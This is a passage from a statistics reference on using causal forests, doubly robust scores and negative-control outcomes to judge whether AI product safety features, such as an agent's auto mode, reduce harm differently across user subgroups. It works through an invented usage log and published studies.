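All experienced users have the same recorded traits, so the forest gives them the same weight. The average product is 0.25 × (−2.25) + 0.75 × (−0.25) = −0.75, and the average square is 0.25 × 0.5625 + 0.75 × 0.0625 = 0.1875. The estimated effect is −0.75 ÷ 0.1875 = −4 per 1,000, although the true effect is zero. For new users, the adoption rate is one sixth and average harm is 7.67 per 1,000. The same calculation gives −2 per 1,000, which is the true effect.

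The score for splitting on experience is 0.6 × 0.4 × (−2 + 4)² = 0.96, while a trait unrelated to harm or adoption would score about zero, so the forest splits on experience. The true effects, −2 and 0, also differ by 2 and would produce the same score. The forest splits on the right trait but ranks the two groups' effects in the wrong order. Many researchers publish a list of the traits that the forest split on most often, but that list would not reveal the mistake.

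### What the forest estimates when a confounder is missing

The same thing happens in general. With accurate predictions and enough data, the formula returns the difference in harm between adopters and non-adopters with traits x. As in the first section, this difference has two parts:

estimate at x = effect on adopters with traits x + b(x)

Here b(x) is the selection bias, meaning the difference in baseline harm, among users with traits x. Under unconfoundedness, b(x) is zero for every x, and the effect on adopters with traits x equals the subgroup effect. Without unconfoundedness, the forest estimates the effect on adopters plus b(x), and both can vary with x. In the invented example, b(x) is 0 for new users and −4 for experienced ones.

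The trees split on differences in this sum, so a difference in bias alone can cause a split. If the feature did nothing for anyone, the estimates would be 0 for new users and −4 for experienced users, and the split would score 3.84, four times as high as before. Bias can also hide a real difference. If the feature prevented 4 cases per 1,000 among new users and none among experienced users, both estimates would be −4 and the split on experience would score 0.

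Adjustment for recorded traits can work well when the researchers control who gets the treatment. Nie and Wager describe a study of calls urging people to vote, in which some people were more likely than others to be assigned one. In a raw comparison of 1.9 million people, a call appeared to raise turnout by 4 percentage points, but after adjustment any effect was smaller than 1 point.

Many researchers use causal forests without that control. *How Do Applied Researchers Use the Causal Forest?* (Rehill, 2024) reviewed 133 applied papers, 72 of which relied on adjustment for recorded traits. Only 18 papers checked unconfoundedness with a placebo test. Most of these tests concerned the average effect, so they provide little evidence about whether the bias differs between subgroups.

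### Honesty and confidence intervals

When a tree tests hundreds of ways to split users, some splits will show a difference in effect by chance. Suppose a feature does nothing, but its use happens to coincide with less harm among users in one region. If the tree splits on region because of that coincidence and the effect is then estimated from the same users, the estimate will show a benefit that doesn't exist.

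Honesty keeps the chance outcomes that led to a split out of that tree's effect estimates. For each tree, the software draws a random sample of users and divides it in half. It uses harm in one half to choose the splits and harm in the other half to estimate the effects. Each tree draws and divides a new sample, so every user eventually contributes to both tasks, but each task has less data. Hou and Fernández-Loría (2025), in *Honesty in Causal Forests*, found that honest forests can need up to 27% more data to be as accurate as forests without honesty. The next section covers this debate.

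Honest estimation protects against chance patterns but not against hidden confounding. In the invented example, careful people are overrepresented among experienced adopters in both halves of the data, so the honest estimate is still −4.

Honesty and random subsamples also make it possible to calculate confidence intervals. Wager and Athey proved that, in large samples, the estimates follow a normal distribution around the true subgroup effect. Their proof assumes unconfoundedness, overlap, effects that change smoothly with the traits, and subsamples of a suitable size.

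To estimate the margin of error, grf grows its trees in small batches, and all the trees in a batch draw on the same random half of the data. If the batches' estimates differ by more than the ordinary variation between trees can explain, the forest's estimate depends heavily on which users are in the data, so the interval should be wide. Athey and colleagues caution that the interval covers random error but not the error from averaging over users who differ somewhat from x. It also leaves out b(x), the bias from hidden confounders.

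### Many sessions from one user

The intervals also assume that the observations are independent, but sessions from the same user are not. If one careless developer has 300 sessions, a forest that treats them as 300 separate people may find a subgroup that consists only of that developer. Honesty does not help if the developer's sessions are split between the half used to choose the splits and the half used to estimate the effects.

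Athey and Wager (2019), in *Estimating Treatment Effects with Causal Forests*, analyzed data on 10,391 students in 76 schools, which the organizers of a workshop had simulated from a real study of a program to improve students' attitudes toward learning. When their forest ignored which school each student attended, the variance of the estimated effects was almost six times as large as when it accounted for schools, and a standard test indicated that the program's effect clearly differed between students. The evidence for those differences disappeared when they tested a forest that ignored schools on schools outside its training data.

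The solution is to sample whole users instead of sessions. Each tree then includes or excludes all of a user's sessions, and predictions for a user come only from trees that excluded that user. If colleagues share projects and settings, the analyst should sample whole organizations. The analyst also has to decide whether to weight users or sessions equally. If sessions count equally, a few very active users can dominate the result.

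### When harm is rare

Serious harm affects about 8 in 1,000 accounts in the invented example, so 96% of random groups of five users would contain no cases. Even large leaves can give imprecise estimates. In a leaf of 1,000 experienced users, the analyst would expect 1.5 cases among the 250 adopters and 7.5 among the 750 non-adopters. The 95% margin of error for the difference would be about ±12 per 1,000, three times the apparent effect of 4 per 1,000. Reducing the margin to ±1 per 1,000 would take about 142,000 users in the leaf. Combining many leaves in a forest helps, but precision is still limited by how much information about harm the log contains.

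Athey and colleagues had a similar problem when they studied how having a third child affects whether mothers work. Their confidence intervals were wide even with data on 334,535 mothers and a minimum leaf size of 800. Serious harm is much rarer than not working, so effects on it may be harder to estimate, although some of the imprecision in their study came from relying on a natural experiment.

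Before fitting a forest, the analyst should therefore count the harmful cases. The invented log contains 8,200, but only 1,200 are among adopters. If the forest divided the accounts into 100 groups of similar size, each would have about 12 cases among adopters, and chance alone could make that number 5 or 19. Larger leaves and fewer traits make the estimates more stable but may hide real differences between groups. The analyst can also study less severe harm, which is more common, if there is reason to think the feature affects it and severe harm similarly.

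### Time until harm

So far, the outcome has been whether a user suffers harm within a fixed period, such as 90 days. This is a problem if some users leave early. If a user closes their account after 40 days without harm, we don't know whether they avoided harm for all 90 days, but leaving them out discards the 40 days we did observe.

*Estimating heterogeneous treatment effects with right-censored data via causal survival forests* (Cui, Kosorok and colleagues, 2020) adapts the causal forest to data in which some users leave before any harm is recorded. The causal survival forest estimates each user's chance of still being under observation at a given time, and gives more weight to users who remain when similar users often leave. For users who left, it keeps the time they are known to have been free of harm and adds an estimate of how much longer they would have stayed free of it.

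*Treatment heterogeneity with right-censored outcomes using grf* (Sverdrup and Wager, 2023) describes how the grf software can estimate either the change in average time without harm, up to a chosen limit, or the change in the probability of reaching that limit without harm. When harm is rare, the change in probability is easier to interpret. If a feature cut harm over 90 days from 10 to 6 per 1,000, and harm was equally likely on any day, the average time without harm would rise by only about four hours.

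In simulations with 2,000 observations, Cui and colleagues found their method was more accurate than four alternatives in all four settings. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect between 83% and 98% of the time, depending on the setting and the user's traits.

The method assumes that, among users with the same recorded traits and the same choice about the feature, leaving is unrelated to when harm would occur. This would be false if people closed their accounts after a near miss or moved their riskiest work to another product. The forest uses traits from the start of follow-up, so it would not adjust for a later near miss even if the log recorded it. Some users of every kind must also remain until the end of the period. If all accounts on one plan close by day 60, the analyst should choose a shorter period.

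The survival version also requires unconfoundedness. *Causal Survival Forests with Negative Controls* (Gao, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version intended to correct for hidden confounders.

### Related methods and simpler ones

Nie and Wager warn that an alternative method, fitting separate models of harm to adopters and non-adopters and subtracting their predictions, can produce false differences, especially when the groups are of very different sizes. The model for the smaller group may smooth out a pattern that the model for the larger group captures, and the subtraction then makes that pattern look like an effect.

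Their own method, the R-learner, uses the same residuals as a causal forest. It looks for the function τ(x) that makes this sum as small as possible, with a penalty for complexity:

Σᵢ [(Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ)) − τ(Xᵢ) (Zᵢ − e(Xᵢ))]²

The analyst can do this with almost any machine learning method, and the causal forest in grf is one version of this approach. *Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026) gives an equivalent description, in which the analyst divides each harm residual by the corresponding adoption residual and fits a weighted regression to the ratios. For experienced users in the invented example, the average ratio is −3 ÷ 0.75 = −4 among adopters and 1 ÷ (−0.25) = −4 among non-adopters.

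The DR-learner, short for "doubly robust", first calculates a score for each user. Athey and Wager use this formula for the score:

scoreᵢ = τ̂(Xᵢ) + (Zᵢ − e(Xᵢ)) ÷ [e(Xᵢ)(1 − e(Xᵢ))] × [Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ) − (Zᵢ − e(Xᵢ)) τ̂(Xᵢ)]

Each user's score starts with an estimated effect and adds a correction based on the part of that user's harm that the models did not predict. Individual scores mean little. In the invented example, an experienced adopter has a score of about 3.97 with harm and −0.028 without it, but the average is −0.004, or −4 per 1,000. The DR-learner then predicts these scores from the recorded traits.

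Averaging the scores over all accounts in the invented example gives an estimated effect of −2.8 per 1,000, the same as the adjusted estimate in the previous section. Applying the residual formula to all accounts at once would give −2.95, because that formula gives more weight to groups in which adoption is closer to 50%.

For a simpler summary, Cui and colleagues recommend fitting a linear regression of the scores on a few chosen traits. Its confidence intervals are usually more reliable than those for the estimated effect on a single kind of user. In their simulations, regressing the forest's estimated effects instead of the scores made the results look much more certain than they were.

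For a small number of groups, an ordinary regression may be enough:

harm = a + b × adopter + c × experienced + d × (adopter and experienced)

In the invented example, b and d are both −2, so the estimated effect is −2 for new users and −4 for experienced ones. A forest, the R-learner and the DR-learner would all give the same two estimates.

The regression is better when the company named a few subgroups in its protocol, when there are only a few hundred cases of harm, or when the data come from a small number of organizations. Outsiders can check it more easily, and it can be better at detecting the differences the company cares about. In Athey and Wager's school data, general tests of the forest's estimates found no significant differences in effect. A simple comparison did find a significant difference (p = 0.003) between schools grouped by their students' average attitudes before the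 program, which was one of two traits the researchers had named in advance. A forest is more useful when there are thousands of cases of harm, many recorded traits and little prior knowledge of which traits matter.

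## Checking whether the subgroup differences are real

A causal forest predicts an effect for every user, and each prediction contains some noise, so the predictions vary even if the feature affects everyone equally. A wide spread is therefore not evidence that some users benefit more than others. Of the 133 applied papers that Rehill reviewed, 33 presented a histogram of the predictions, which can't separate real differences from noise. Thirty-five listed the traits the forest split on most, but such lists usually have no confidence intervals. Only nine used a rank-based test like the one described below.

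To check whether the differences are real, the analyst can reduce the forest's predictions to a few claims and test them on data the forest has not seen. The analyst randomly splits the users into two parts, fits the forest on one, and uses it to predict the effect for each user in the other. The analyst then ranks the users in the second part by predicted reduction in harm and uses the harm they actually suffered to estimate the average effect separately for high-ranked and low-ranked users.

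*Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) developed this approach for cases where researchers don't know in advance which traits matter. The paper applied it to a vaccination program in India, where the government wanted to use the most effective but expensive version only in the places where it would help most. The 2017 working paper of the same name simulated a treatment with no effect on anyone. Sorting people by a random forest's predictions and averaging those predictions within each group made the treatment seem to affect the groups very differently. Estimates from the outcomes in the other half of the data were much closer to zero.

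### Doubly robust scores

In a log, a simple comparison of adopters and non-adopters within each ranked group would still mix the feature's effect with differences in recorded traits. To adjust for them, the analyst calculates the doubly robust score from the previous section for every user in the test data. Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, write it with separate predictions of harm with and without the feature:

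scoreᵢ = m(Xᵢ, 1) − m(Xᵢ, 0) + (Zᵢ − e(Xᵢ)) ÷ [e(Xᵢ)(1 − e(Xᵢ))] × [Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ, Zᵢ)]

For users with traits x, these predictions are m(x, 1) and m(x, 0), so the first two terms give a predicted effect. The last bracket is the user's actual harm minus the harm predicted for the choice they made. The fraction in the middle is a weight, equal to 1 ÷ e(Xᵢ) for adopters and −1 ÷ (1 − e(Xᵢ)) for non-adopters. If a quarter of similar users adopted the feature, each adopter's prediction error is multiplied by four, because that adopter represents four users.

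The score is "doubly robust" because its average is correct if either the harm model or the adoption model is correct. Among experienced users in the invented example, harm is 6 per 1,000 for adopters and 10 for non-adopters, and a quarter adopt. Suppose the adoption model is right but the harm model wrongly predicts 8 for everyone, so the predicted effect is zero. The adopters' errors average −2 and add 0.25 × 4 × (−2) = −2 to the average score. The non-adopters' errors average 2 and add 0.75 × (−1.33) × 2 = −2. The average score is therefore −4, which matches the difference in the log. If instead the harm model is right and the adoption model wrongly predicts 50%, the errors average zero and the average score equals the predicted effect, which is also −4.

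The true effect is zero, so both versions are wrong. Double robustness protects against a mistake in one of the two models, but not against a trait missing from both.

### Three tests of the ranking

The calibration regression tests whether differences in predicted effects match differences in estimated effects:

score = b₁ + b₂ × (predicted effect − average predicted effect)

The intercept b₁ estimates the average effect. The slope b₂ estimates the covariance between the true and predicted effects, divided by the variance of the predicted effects. With a slope of 1, users whose predicted effects differ by 3 cases per 1,000 have true effects that differ by 3 on average. With a slope of 0.3, their true effects differ by about 1 on average, so the differences between users are real, but the forest's predictions of them are too large.

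The forest passes if the slope is clearly above zero, which means that effects differ between users and that the forest can partly predict how. A slope near zero can mean that the feature affects everyone equally, that the forest failed to find the differences, or that there is too little data to tell. The software package grf includes a version of this test with a separate coefficient for the average prediction. According to the grf documentation's *Omnibus evaluation of the quality of the random forest estimates via calibration*, a value of 1 for that coefficient suggests that the average prediction is correct. It is not evidence that effects differ between subgroups.

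To estimate sorted-group effects, the analyst divides the ranked users into, say, five equal groups and averages the scores in each. The ranking passes this check if the averages rise with predicted benefit and differ by more than chance would explain. The analyst can then compare the recorded traits of the top and bottom groups to describe who benefits. *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022) does not assume that the groups' effects follow the predicted order. If the middle group benefits most, effects may well differ, but the ranking is a poor basis for deciding who should get the feature.

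Chernozhukov and colleagues designed their tests for experiments, where researchers know each person's probability of treatment. *Group Average Treatment Effects for Observational Studies* (2019) extends the sorted-group method to data without random assignment, where researchers must estimate that probability and assume unconfoundedness.

The rank-weighted average treatment effect, or RATE, avoids having to choose the number of groups. For each share u of users at the top of the ranking, the analyst calculates:

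extra benefit(u) = average benefit in the top share u − average benefit among all users

The RATE is a weighted average of this quantity over all values of u. A value clearly above zero means high-ranked users benefit more than average, and a negative value means they benefit less. A value near zero means either that effects don't differ between users or that the ranking doesn't capture the differences. Yadlowsky and colleagues found no significant variation in effects in two blood pressure treatment trials, but strong evidence of it for some campaigns in a large advertising trial.

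The choice of weights affects how easily the test detects a difference. With equal weights for every u, the result depends heavily on the highest-ranked users. In simulations by Yadlowsky and colleagues, equal weights worked better when only about a tenth of people responded to the treatment. Weights proportional to u, which produce a measure called the Qini coefficient, worked better when more than half responded. The company should choose the weights in its protocol.

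The results of all three tests depend on how the data are split. An analyst who tries several random splits may keep the one that gives the expected answer, even unintentionally. In their working paper, Chernozhukov and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis over many splits and reporting the median estimate. To allow for the extra uncertainty, the analyst doubles the median p-value and uses the median lower and upper limits of the 95% intervals as a 90% interval. In a published comment, Imai and Li (2025) agree that this method accounts for the variation between splits, but object that it requires a prohibitive amount of computation with complex models.

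### Many comparisons and thin subgroups

Subgroup analyses are common even in experiments. Chernozhukov and colleagues found at least one in 76 of 189 randomized trials in leading economics journals. If the 20 tests of a useless feature described earlier are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction is a simple solution that divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 20 needs a p-value below 0.0025.

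Rehill suggests testing for any differences at all before examining particular subgroups, for example with a RATE on separate data. This replaces many tests with one, but looking for differences without a prior guess requires more data than testing a specific one. Chernozhukov and colleagues therefore advise researchers to name in advance any difference they consider important.

The analyst also has to test the difference between subgroups directly. Suppose the estimated effect is −3 ± 2 per 1,000 on one subscription plan and −1.5 ± 2 on another. Only the first is significant, but the difference between them is 1.5 ± 2.8, so the data don't show that the feature works better on the first plan.

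Overlap can also fail in one subgroup while looking fine overall. In a hypothetical subgroup of 10,000 users with a 1% adoption rate, one harmful case among the 100 adopters changes the estimated effect by 10 per 1,000, which is more than the harm rate in most of this reference's examples. Rehill found that only 23 of the reviewed papers checked overlap, and argues that the assumptions must hold in every group for which researchers report a result. For each group, a company should publish the range of propensity scores and the number of harmful cases among adopters and non-adopters.

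### Why predictions for some users can be far off

A forest that passes these tests can still be badly wrong about particular users. In *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects*, Cattaneo, Klusowski and Yu (2026) proved that a single causal tree's largest error across all kinds of users can shrink more slowly than any power of the sample size, even when assignment is random and the treatment has the same effect on everyone.

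With 100 times as much data, the typical error of an ordinary average falls to a tenth. The largest error from these trees can shrink much more slowly. However large the sample, there is some chance that this error exceeds a certain limit, and that limit falls by only about a fifth when the data grow a hundredfold.

This happens because some leaves contain very few users. When the feature's effect doesn't differ between users, noise alone determines which split scores highest. A split near the edge of a trait's range, such as one that separates the 50 accounts with the most sessions, leaves few users on one side. The estimated effect for so few users varies so much by chance that the apparent difference can outweigh the score's penalty for small groups. If 10 of those 50 accounts are adopters, and one adopter but no non-adopter is harmed, the tree estimates that the feature adds 100 cases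 of harm per 1,000 users. Later splits can divide this group further but can't add users to it.

Honesty does not solve the problem, because the half of the data used to estimate effects also has few users in that leaf. Cattaneo and colleagues show that honesty improves the limit on accuracy only by a factor that grows extremely slowly with the sample size.

The average error can still be small, because few users fall into such leaves. In simulations with 1,000 people and two traits, errors were smallest for people in the middle of the range and grew toward the edges. Deeper trees increased the errors. The same pattern appeared with traits taken from a real study of job training. A safety team may care most about users at the edges, such as those with the most sessions or the broadest permissions.

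The mathematical guarantees for causal forests assume that each split leaves at least a fixed fraction of the users, say 5%, on either side. This assumption excludes these splits, so the guarantees don't cover the trees that Cattaneo and colleagues studied. Their proof concerns single trees, and averaging many trees reduces noise, but they describe valid confidence intervals for forests without such restrictions as an open problem. Setting a minimum leaf size also helps, although larger leaves can hide real differences. The analyst should report these settings and base claims on averages over large groups, not on predictions for individuals.

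### When honesty helps

Hou and Fernández-Loría compared forests with and without honesty on 7,500 partly simulated datasets, each with 4,802 observations and 58 traits. They knew the true effects and assigned treatment at random. They excluded 496 datasets in which neither kind of forest detected any differences in effect. Forests without honesty were more accurate in about 75% of the remaining 7,004.

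Honesty makes estimates less variable but can cause a forest to miss the right splits, so it reduced accuracy most where differences between people were large compared with the noise. The previous section's figure of 27% more data comes from such datasets. In the tenth of datasets with the weakest signal, honest forests needed about 7% less data than forests without honesty. Wrongly dropping honesty also reduced accuracy slightly more, on average, than wrongly using it. The best approach overall was to use honesty unless validation data clearly favored dropping it.

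Serious harm from an AI product is rare, so a deployment log will often resemble the datasets with a weak signal. Hou and Fernández-Loría also note that confidence intervals and tests, which a company needs to make a public claim, have better theoretical support when the forest is honest. They suggest an analyst could use an honest forest for intervals and tests and a separate forest without honesty for individual predictions. They add that a causal forest may be the wrong tool when the signal is very weak.

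### Relative and absolute effects

Whether a feature "works better" for some users can depend on how the analyst measures the effect. Suppose a feature cuts harm from 2 to 1 per 1,000 low-risk users and from 20 to 10 per 1,000 high-risk users. It halves the risk in both groups but prevents ten times as many cases per user in the high-risk group. A causal forest estimates absolute differences, so it would show a large subgroup difference even though the relative effect is identical.

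The absolute effect is the right one for deciding where to extend the feature, because it gives the number of cases prevented. The relative effect is often a better guide to whether the feature itself works differently for different people. A company can avoid confusion by publishing each group's harm rates with and without the feature.

If the relative effect is similar for everyone, ranking users by their risk without the feature may work as well as ranking them by predicted benefit. Yadlowsky and colleagues point out that there is often much more data for predicting risk than for predicting effects. But the people at highest risk do not always benefit most. Some patients, for example, are too ill for a treatment to help. Analysts can use the RATE to compare the two rankings on the same test data.

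### Users made worse off

A feature that reduces harm on average can still cause harm to some users. Auto mode might block a dangerous command in one session, while in another the developer stops paying attention because the classifier is on, and the classifier misses something the developer would have caught. Kallus (2022) shows in *What's the Harm?* that even a perfect experiment usually can't reveal how many people a treatment makes worse off, because we can't observe the same person's outcome both with and without it. Suppose each person would be either harmed or unharmed with the treatment, and either harmed or unharmed without it. If all four combinations are equally common, the average effect is zero, although the treatment makes a quarter of people worse off.

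The data do limit how large this share can be. Kallus codes 1 as the good outcome; with 1 as harm, as here, the bounds are:

lowest possible share = average of max{m(X, 1) − m(X, 0), 0}

highest possible share = average of min{m(X, 1), 1 − m(X, 0)}

For new users in the invented example, harm is 6 per 1,000 with the feature and 8 per 1,000 without it. Given these rates, the feature could cause anywhere from 0 to 6 cases of harm per 1,000 users. It prevents 2 cases if it causes none, and 8 if it causes 6, so the average effect is −2 per 1,000 either way. When harm is rare, the upper bound is the harm rate with the feature.

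Recorded traits can narrow the range of possible values for the share of users made worse off. Suppose another feature also cuts average harm from 8 to 6 per 1,000 users. Half the users are on an operating system where harm falls from 12 to 6, and half are on one where it rises from 4 to 6. The feature must then make at least 1 user in 1,000 worse off. Kallus found a real case of this in French job counseling data, where switching from a private to a public provider slightly improved the average chance of finding work. Without recorded traits, the data were compatible with the switch making nobody worse off, but with them the lower bound on the share made worse off was above zero. These bounds also assume unconfoundedness, so they can be wrong in a log with hidden bias.

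### A false finding that passes every test

In the invented example, the feature does nothing for experienced users, but careful people are more common among those who adopt it. Suppose the analyst fits a forest on one half of the log to rank users, tests the ranking on the other half, then swaps the halves so that all one million accounts contribute. The forest ranks experienced users, who are 40% of the total, above new users.

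| Invented example | Estimate from the log | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on new users, per 1,000 | −2 | −2 |
| Effect on experienced users, per 1,000 | −4 | 0 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | −1 |
| Extra benefit in the top-ranked 40%, per 1,000 | 1.2 | −1.2 |

The 95% confidence interval for experienced users runs from about −4.6 to −3.4 per 1,000. The difference between the two groups is 2 ± 0.8, which would remain significant after a correction for 20 comparisons. Overlap is good, since a quarter of experienced users and a sixth of new users adopt the feature, and the experienced adopters alone have 600 harmful cases. The calibration slope looks perfect, but the true slope is −1 because the forest ranked the two groups in the wrong order.

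The finding passes these checks because they only test for chance and can't detect confounding. The hidden bias is the same in both halves of the log, and it would reappear in next year's log if users kept choosing the feature for the same reasons.

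## Testing for hidden confounding with negative-control outcomes

The tests in the previous section can't detect hidden bias because the analyst doesn't know the feature's true effect on harm. A negative-control outcome is something the feature cannot affect, so the true effect on it is zero. The analyst repeats the analysis with the control outcome in place of harm, keeping the same users, start dates and adjustments. If adopters and non-adopters still differ on the control outcome by more than chance would explain, something other than the feature caused the difference, and it may also have biased the estimate for harm.

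Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, credit a 2010 paper by Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen with making the term popular in epidemiology. Its authors borrowed the idea from the laboratory, where researchers often repeat an experiment without the key ingredient to see whether the result still appears. They set two requirements:

- The treatment does not affect the control outcome, directly or indirectly.
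- The control outcome shares the hidden causes of the outcome being studied. Here, the unrecorded traits that influence both adoption and harm must also influence the control.

Researchers often neglect the second requirement. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, of which only 4.3% explained why the control should share the bias of the main comparison. Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2014), in *Interpreting observational studies*, use the example of a study of one food's effect on health. Other foods are probably good controls, but the last digit of a person's zip code is not. The digit has no effect on health, but it is also unrelated to why people choose what they eat, so it would show no bias even in a very biased study.

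### Flu vaccination before the flu season

One well-known use of negative controls comes from research on flu vaccines. Many observational studies had found that vaccinated older people were much less likely to die during the flu season than unvaccinated ones. In *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors*, Lisa Jackson and colleagues (2006) followed 72,527 people aged 65 and over for eight years. They made the same comparison before each flu season, when there was little flu for the vaccine to prevent, and again after the season ended.

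| Risk for vaccinated people relative to unvaccinated people | Before flu season | During flu season | After flu season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Hospitalization for pneumonia or influenza | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

Vaccinated people were 61% less likely than unvaccinated people to die before flu season and 44% less likely during it. Jackson and colleagues concluded that relatively healthy people were more likely to get vaccinated, and that a bias of this size could account for the entire apparent benefit during the season. Adjusting for the illnesses in people's medical records didn't help, because it moved the estimated relative risks further from 1 before, during and after the season.

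The bias also shrank over time, perhaps because many of the people who were too ill to get vaccinated died within a few months. During the season, it was probably somewhere between its levels before and after. On a ratio scale, the midpoint between the before and after estimates is √(0.39 × 0.74) = 0.54 for deaths and 0.83 for hospitalizations. The estimates during the season were 0.56 and 0.82, which is about what a fading bias alone would produce. This calculation is rough, and the vaccine may still have worked. Most older people who die in winter do not die of flu, so even a good vaccine might change total deaths only slightly.

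A later study used the same control to check a better adjustment. According to the medical news outlet MDedge, researchers led by Michael Jackson found that vaccination appeared to reduce the risk of pneumonia by 40% before flu season, when it could not have had that effect. The apparent benefit almost disappeared after the researchers adjusted for frailty and illness.

### Choosing controls in a usage log

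To rule out outcomes the feature could affect, a company can start with the feature's documentation, which should list what it blocks, and then ask the engineers about indirect effects, such as people using the product more. The company should also name the hidden traits it is worried about, such as carelessness or access to production systems, because a good control has to depend on them.

An obvious negative-control outcome is the same harm measured before adoption. The feature can't have affected earlier harm, which usually has the same causes as later harm. Imbens and Xu's placebo test used earnings from before the job training in this way. In the invented example, suppose the company has data from an earlier period of the same length, before anyone had the feature. In that period, experienced users who later adopted the feature had 6 cases of harm per 1,000, and those who did not had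 10. The difference of −4 ± 0.6 per 1,000 is the hidden bias in the estimate for experienced users.

However, new users have no earlier period to check. The control is also useless if the protocol admits only accounts without previous harm, since both groups then have a rate of zero by design. If people adopt the feature because they have just suffered harm, adopters will have more earlier harm than other users, even if their risk soon returns to normal. Ignoring the last few weeks before the start date reduces this problem. Judging from the flu study, the bias before treatment may also be larger than the bias later on.

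The company can also look at a harm that the feature doesn't affect. Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT limits outside connections, but it doesn't stop someone from logging in with a stolen password. If attackers target adopters more than other users, adopters should also have their accounts stolen more often. But people who turn on Lockdown Mode may also protect their passwords better, which could hide the difference.

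For auto mode in Claude Code, a candidate might be ordinary bugs in the agent's code, since the classifier doesn't check for them. This control fails because auto mode lets the agent work longer without interruption, so it may write more code, with more bugs, for the same user.

Users' own careless acts are more promising as negative controls. People sometimes paste passwords or access keys into a prompt, and an automatic scanner can count how often they do. A feature that reviews the agent's actions doesn't check what users type, and people who are careless with passwords may well be careless with databases too. The feature could still affect the count indirectly, because if a session in auto mode needs fewer prompts, users have fewer chances to paste a secret. To avoid this, the company could count only secrets in the opening message of each account's first session after the start date,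 since both groups write that message before the agent has done anything.

### Harm that the user requested

Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions already seems to include a negative-control outcome, because the grading separated harm that users requested from harm that they did not. If auto mode blocked only actions that users did not want, it would have no effect on requested harm. A difference in requested harm between the modes would then suggest that different users chose them or that users chose them for different work.

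Auto mode refuses some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, even if the user asks for them. According to Anthropic, customers can also add their own rules that apply even when a user in their organization requests the action.

In a hypothetical case, the two modes have equal numbers of sessions, and users in each mode ask for 50 harmful actions, of which 20 are uploads of secrets. Auto mode refuses its 20 uploads, and the users repeat them under manual approval. The log then contains 30 requested harmful actions in auto mode and 70 under manual approval. An analyst who trusted this control would conclude that auto mode attracts much more careful users, although the users did not differ.

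Excluding the kinds of action that auto mode always refuses would help, but customers' own rules vary. The classifier may also block a requested deletion until the user confirms it, and some users will then change their minds. Counting requests instead of completed actions is safer, as long as users don't stop asking for things they expect auto mode to refuse.

### Pasted secrets in the invented example

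In the invented example, the company's log shows which accounts pasted a secret into a prompt. Suppose that 10 in 1,000 careful users and 30 in 1,000 careless users did so, and that the feature does not affect whether they do.

| Invented example: accounts with a pasted secret, per 1,000 | New users | Experienced users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 20 | 15 | 17.5 |
| Non-adopters | 20 | 25 | 21.9 |
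| Difference | 0 | −10 | −4.4 |

Among new users, half of the adopters and half of the non-adopters are careful, so both groups have the same rate. Among experienced users, careful people make up 75% of adopters and 25% of non-adopters, so the adopters' rate is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 30 = 15 per 1,000 and the non-adopters' rate is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 30 = 25 per 1,000. With this many accounts, the 95% margin of error is about ±1 per 1,000 in both subgroups.

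A company that saw only the pooled difference of −4.4 would know there was a problem but not which users it affected. It might discard all its results, including the correct estimate for new users. The separate tests show that the problem is among experienced users. They support the estimated effect of −2 for new users and cast doubt on the estimate of −4 for experienced users, which reverses the company's view of whom the feature helps.

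A pooled test can also miss bias completely. Suppose that, among new users, careless people were more likely to adopt the feature, so adopters had 6.7 more pasted secrets per 1,000 than non-adopters. After adjusting for experience, the overall difference would be 0.6 × 6.7 + 0.4 × (−10), or about zero, even though both subgroup estimates were biased. The company should therefore run the test in every subgroup it reports results for.

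The feature may still have an effect even if the test fails. In this example, the true effect on experienced users is zero, but the company doesn't know that. It can look for a better adjustment and run the test again, as the flu researchers did. Suppose it adjusts for whether users save a copy of their code before each task, which removed over half of the bias in the harm estimate earlier. If this habit is linked to pasting only through carefulness, the difference in pasted secrets shrinks from −10 to −4.3, which shows that a good deal of hidden bias remains.

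An analyst who keeps adding variables until the negative control shows no difference may only be fitting the adjustment to that control. A second negative control, set aside until the adjustment is final, provides a better test.

### Why a pass is weak evidence

The test may show no difference simply because there is too little data. Suppose the company has only 1,000 adopters and 3,000 non-adopters among its experienced users, and its negative-control outcome is a tenth as common as pasted secrets. The same mix of careful and careless people gives rates of 1.5 and 2.5 per 1,000, a difference of −1.0. The standard error is 1.5, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4.0 to 2.0. The test would miss the bias about nine times in ten.

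This bias is as serious as before, since adopters' rate is still 40% below non-adopters'. But we expect only 1.5 cases among adopters and 7.5 among non-adopters. The interval for the difference in rates includes −2.5, which would mean that adopters never did the careless act, so the data can't rule out any amount of bias in the feature's favor.

To have an 80% chance of detecting the bias, the company would need about 73,000 accounts if it used the rare control, but only about 7,200 if it used pasted secrets. A common control outcome is therefore much more useful than a rare one, which is a reason not to use earlier harm as the control unless the log is very large.

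*The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* (2025) describes two ways to test for hidden bias. A falsification test assumes the bias is within some limit and checks for evidence against that assumption. Failing to find such evidence doesn't show that the bias is small. An equivalence test assumes the bias is too large, and the study passes only if the data rule that out. Regulators use a closely related method, bioequivalence testing, to check that a generic drug acts enough like the original.

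The company can set a limit for a control outcome in its protocol, such as 10% of the non-adopters' rate. The control passes if the whole confidence interval is within the limit. For new users in the invented example, the interval for pasted secrets is about ±1 on a rate of 20, or ±5%, so the control passes. The small study with the rare control fails, although an ordinary significance test would have detected no problem.

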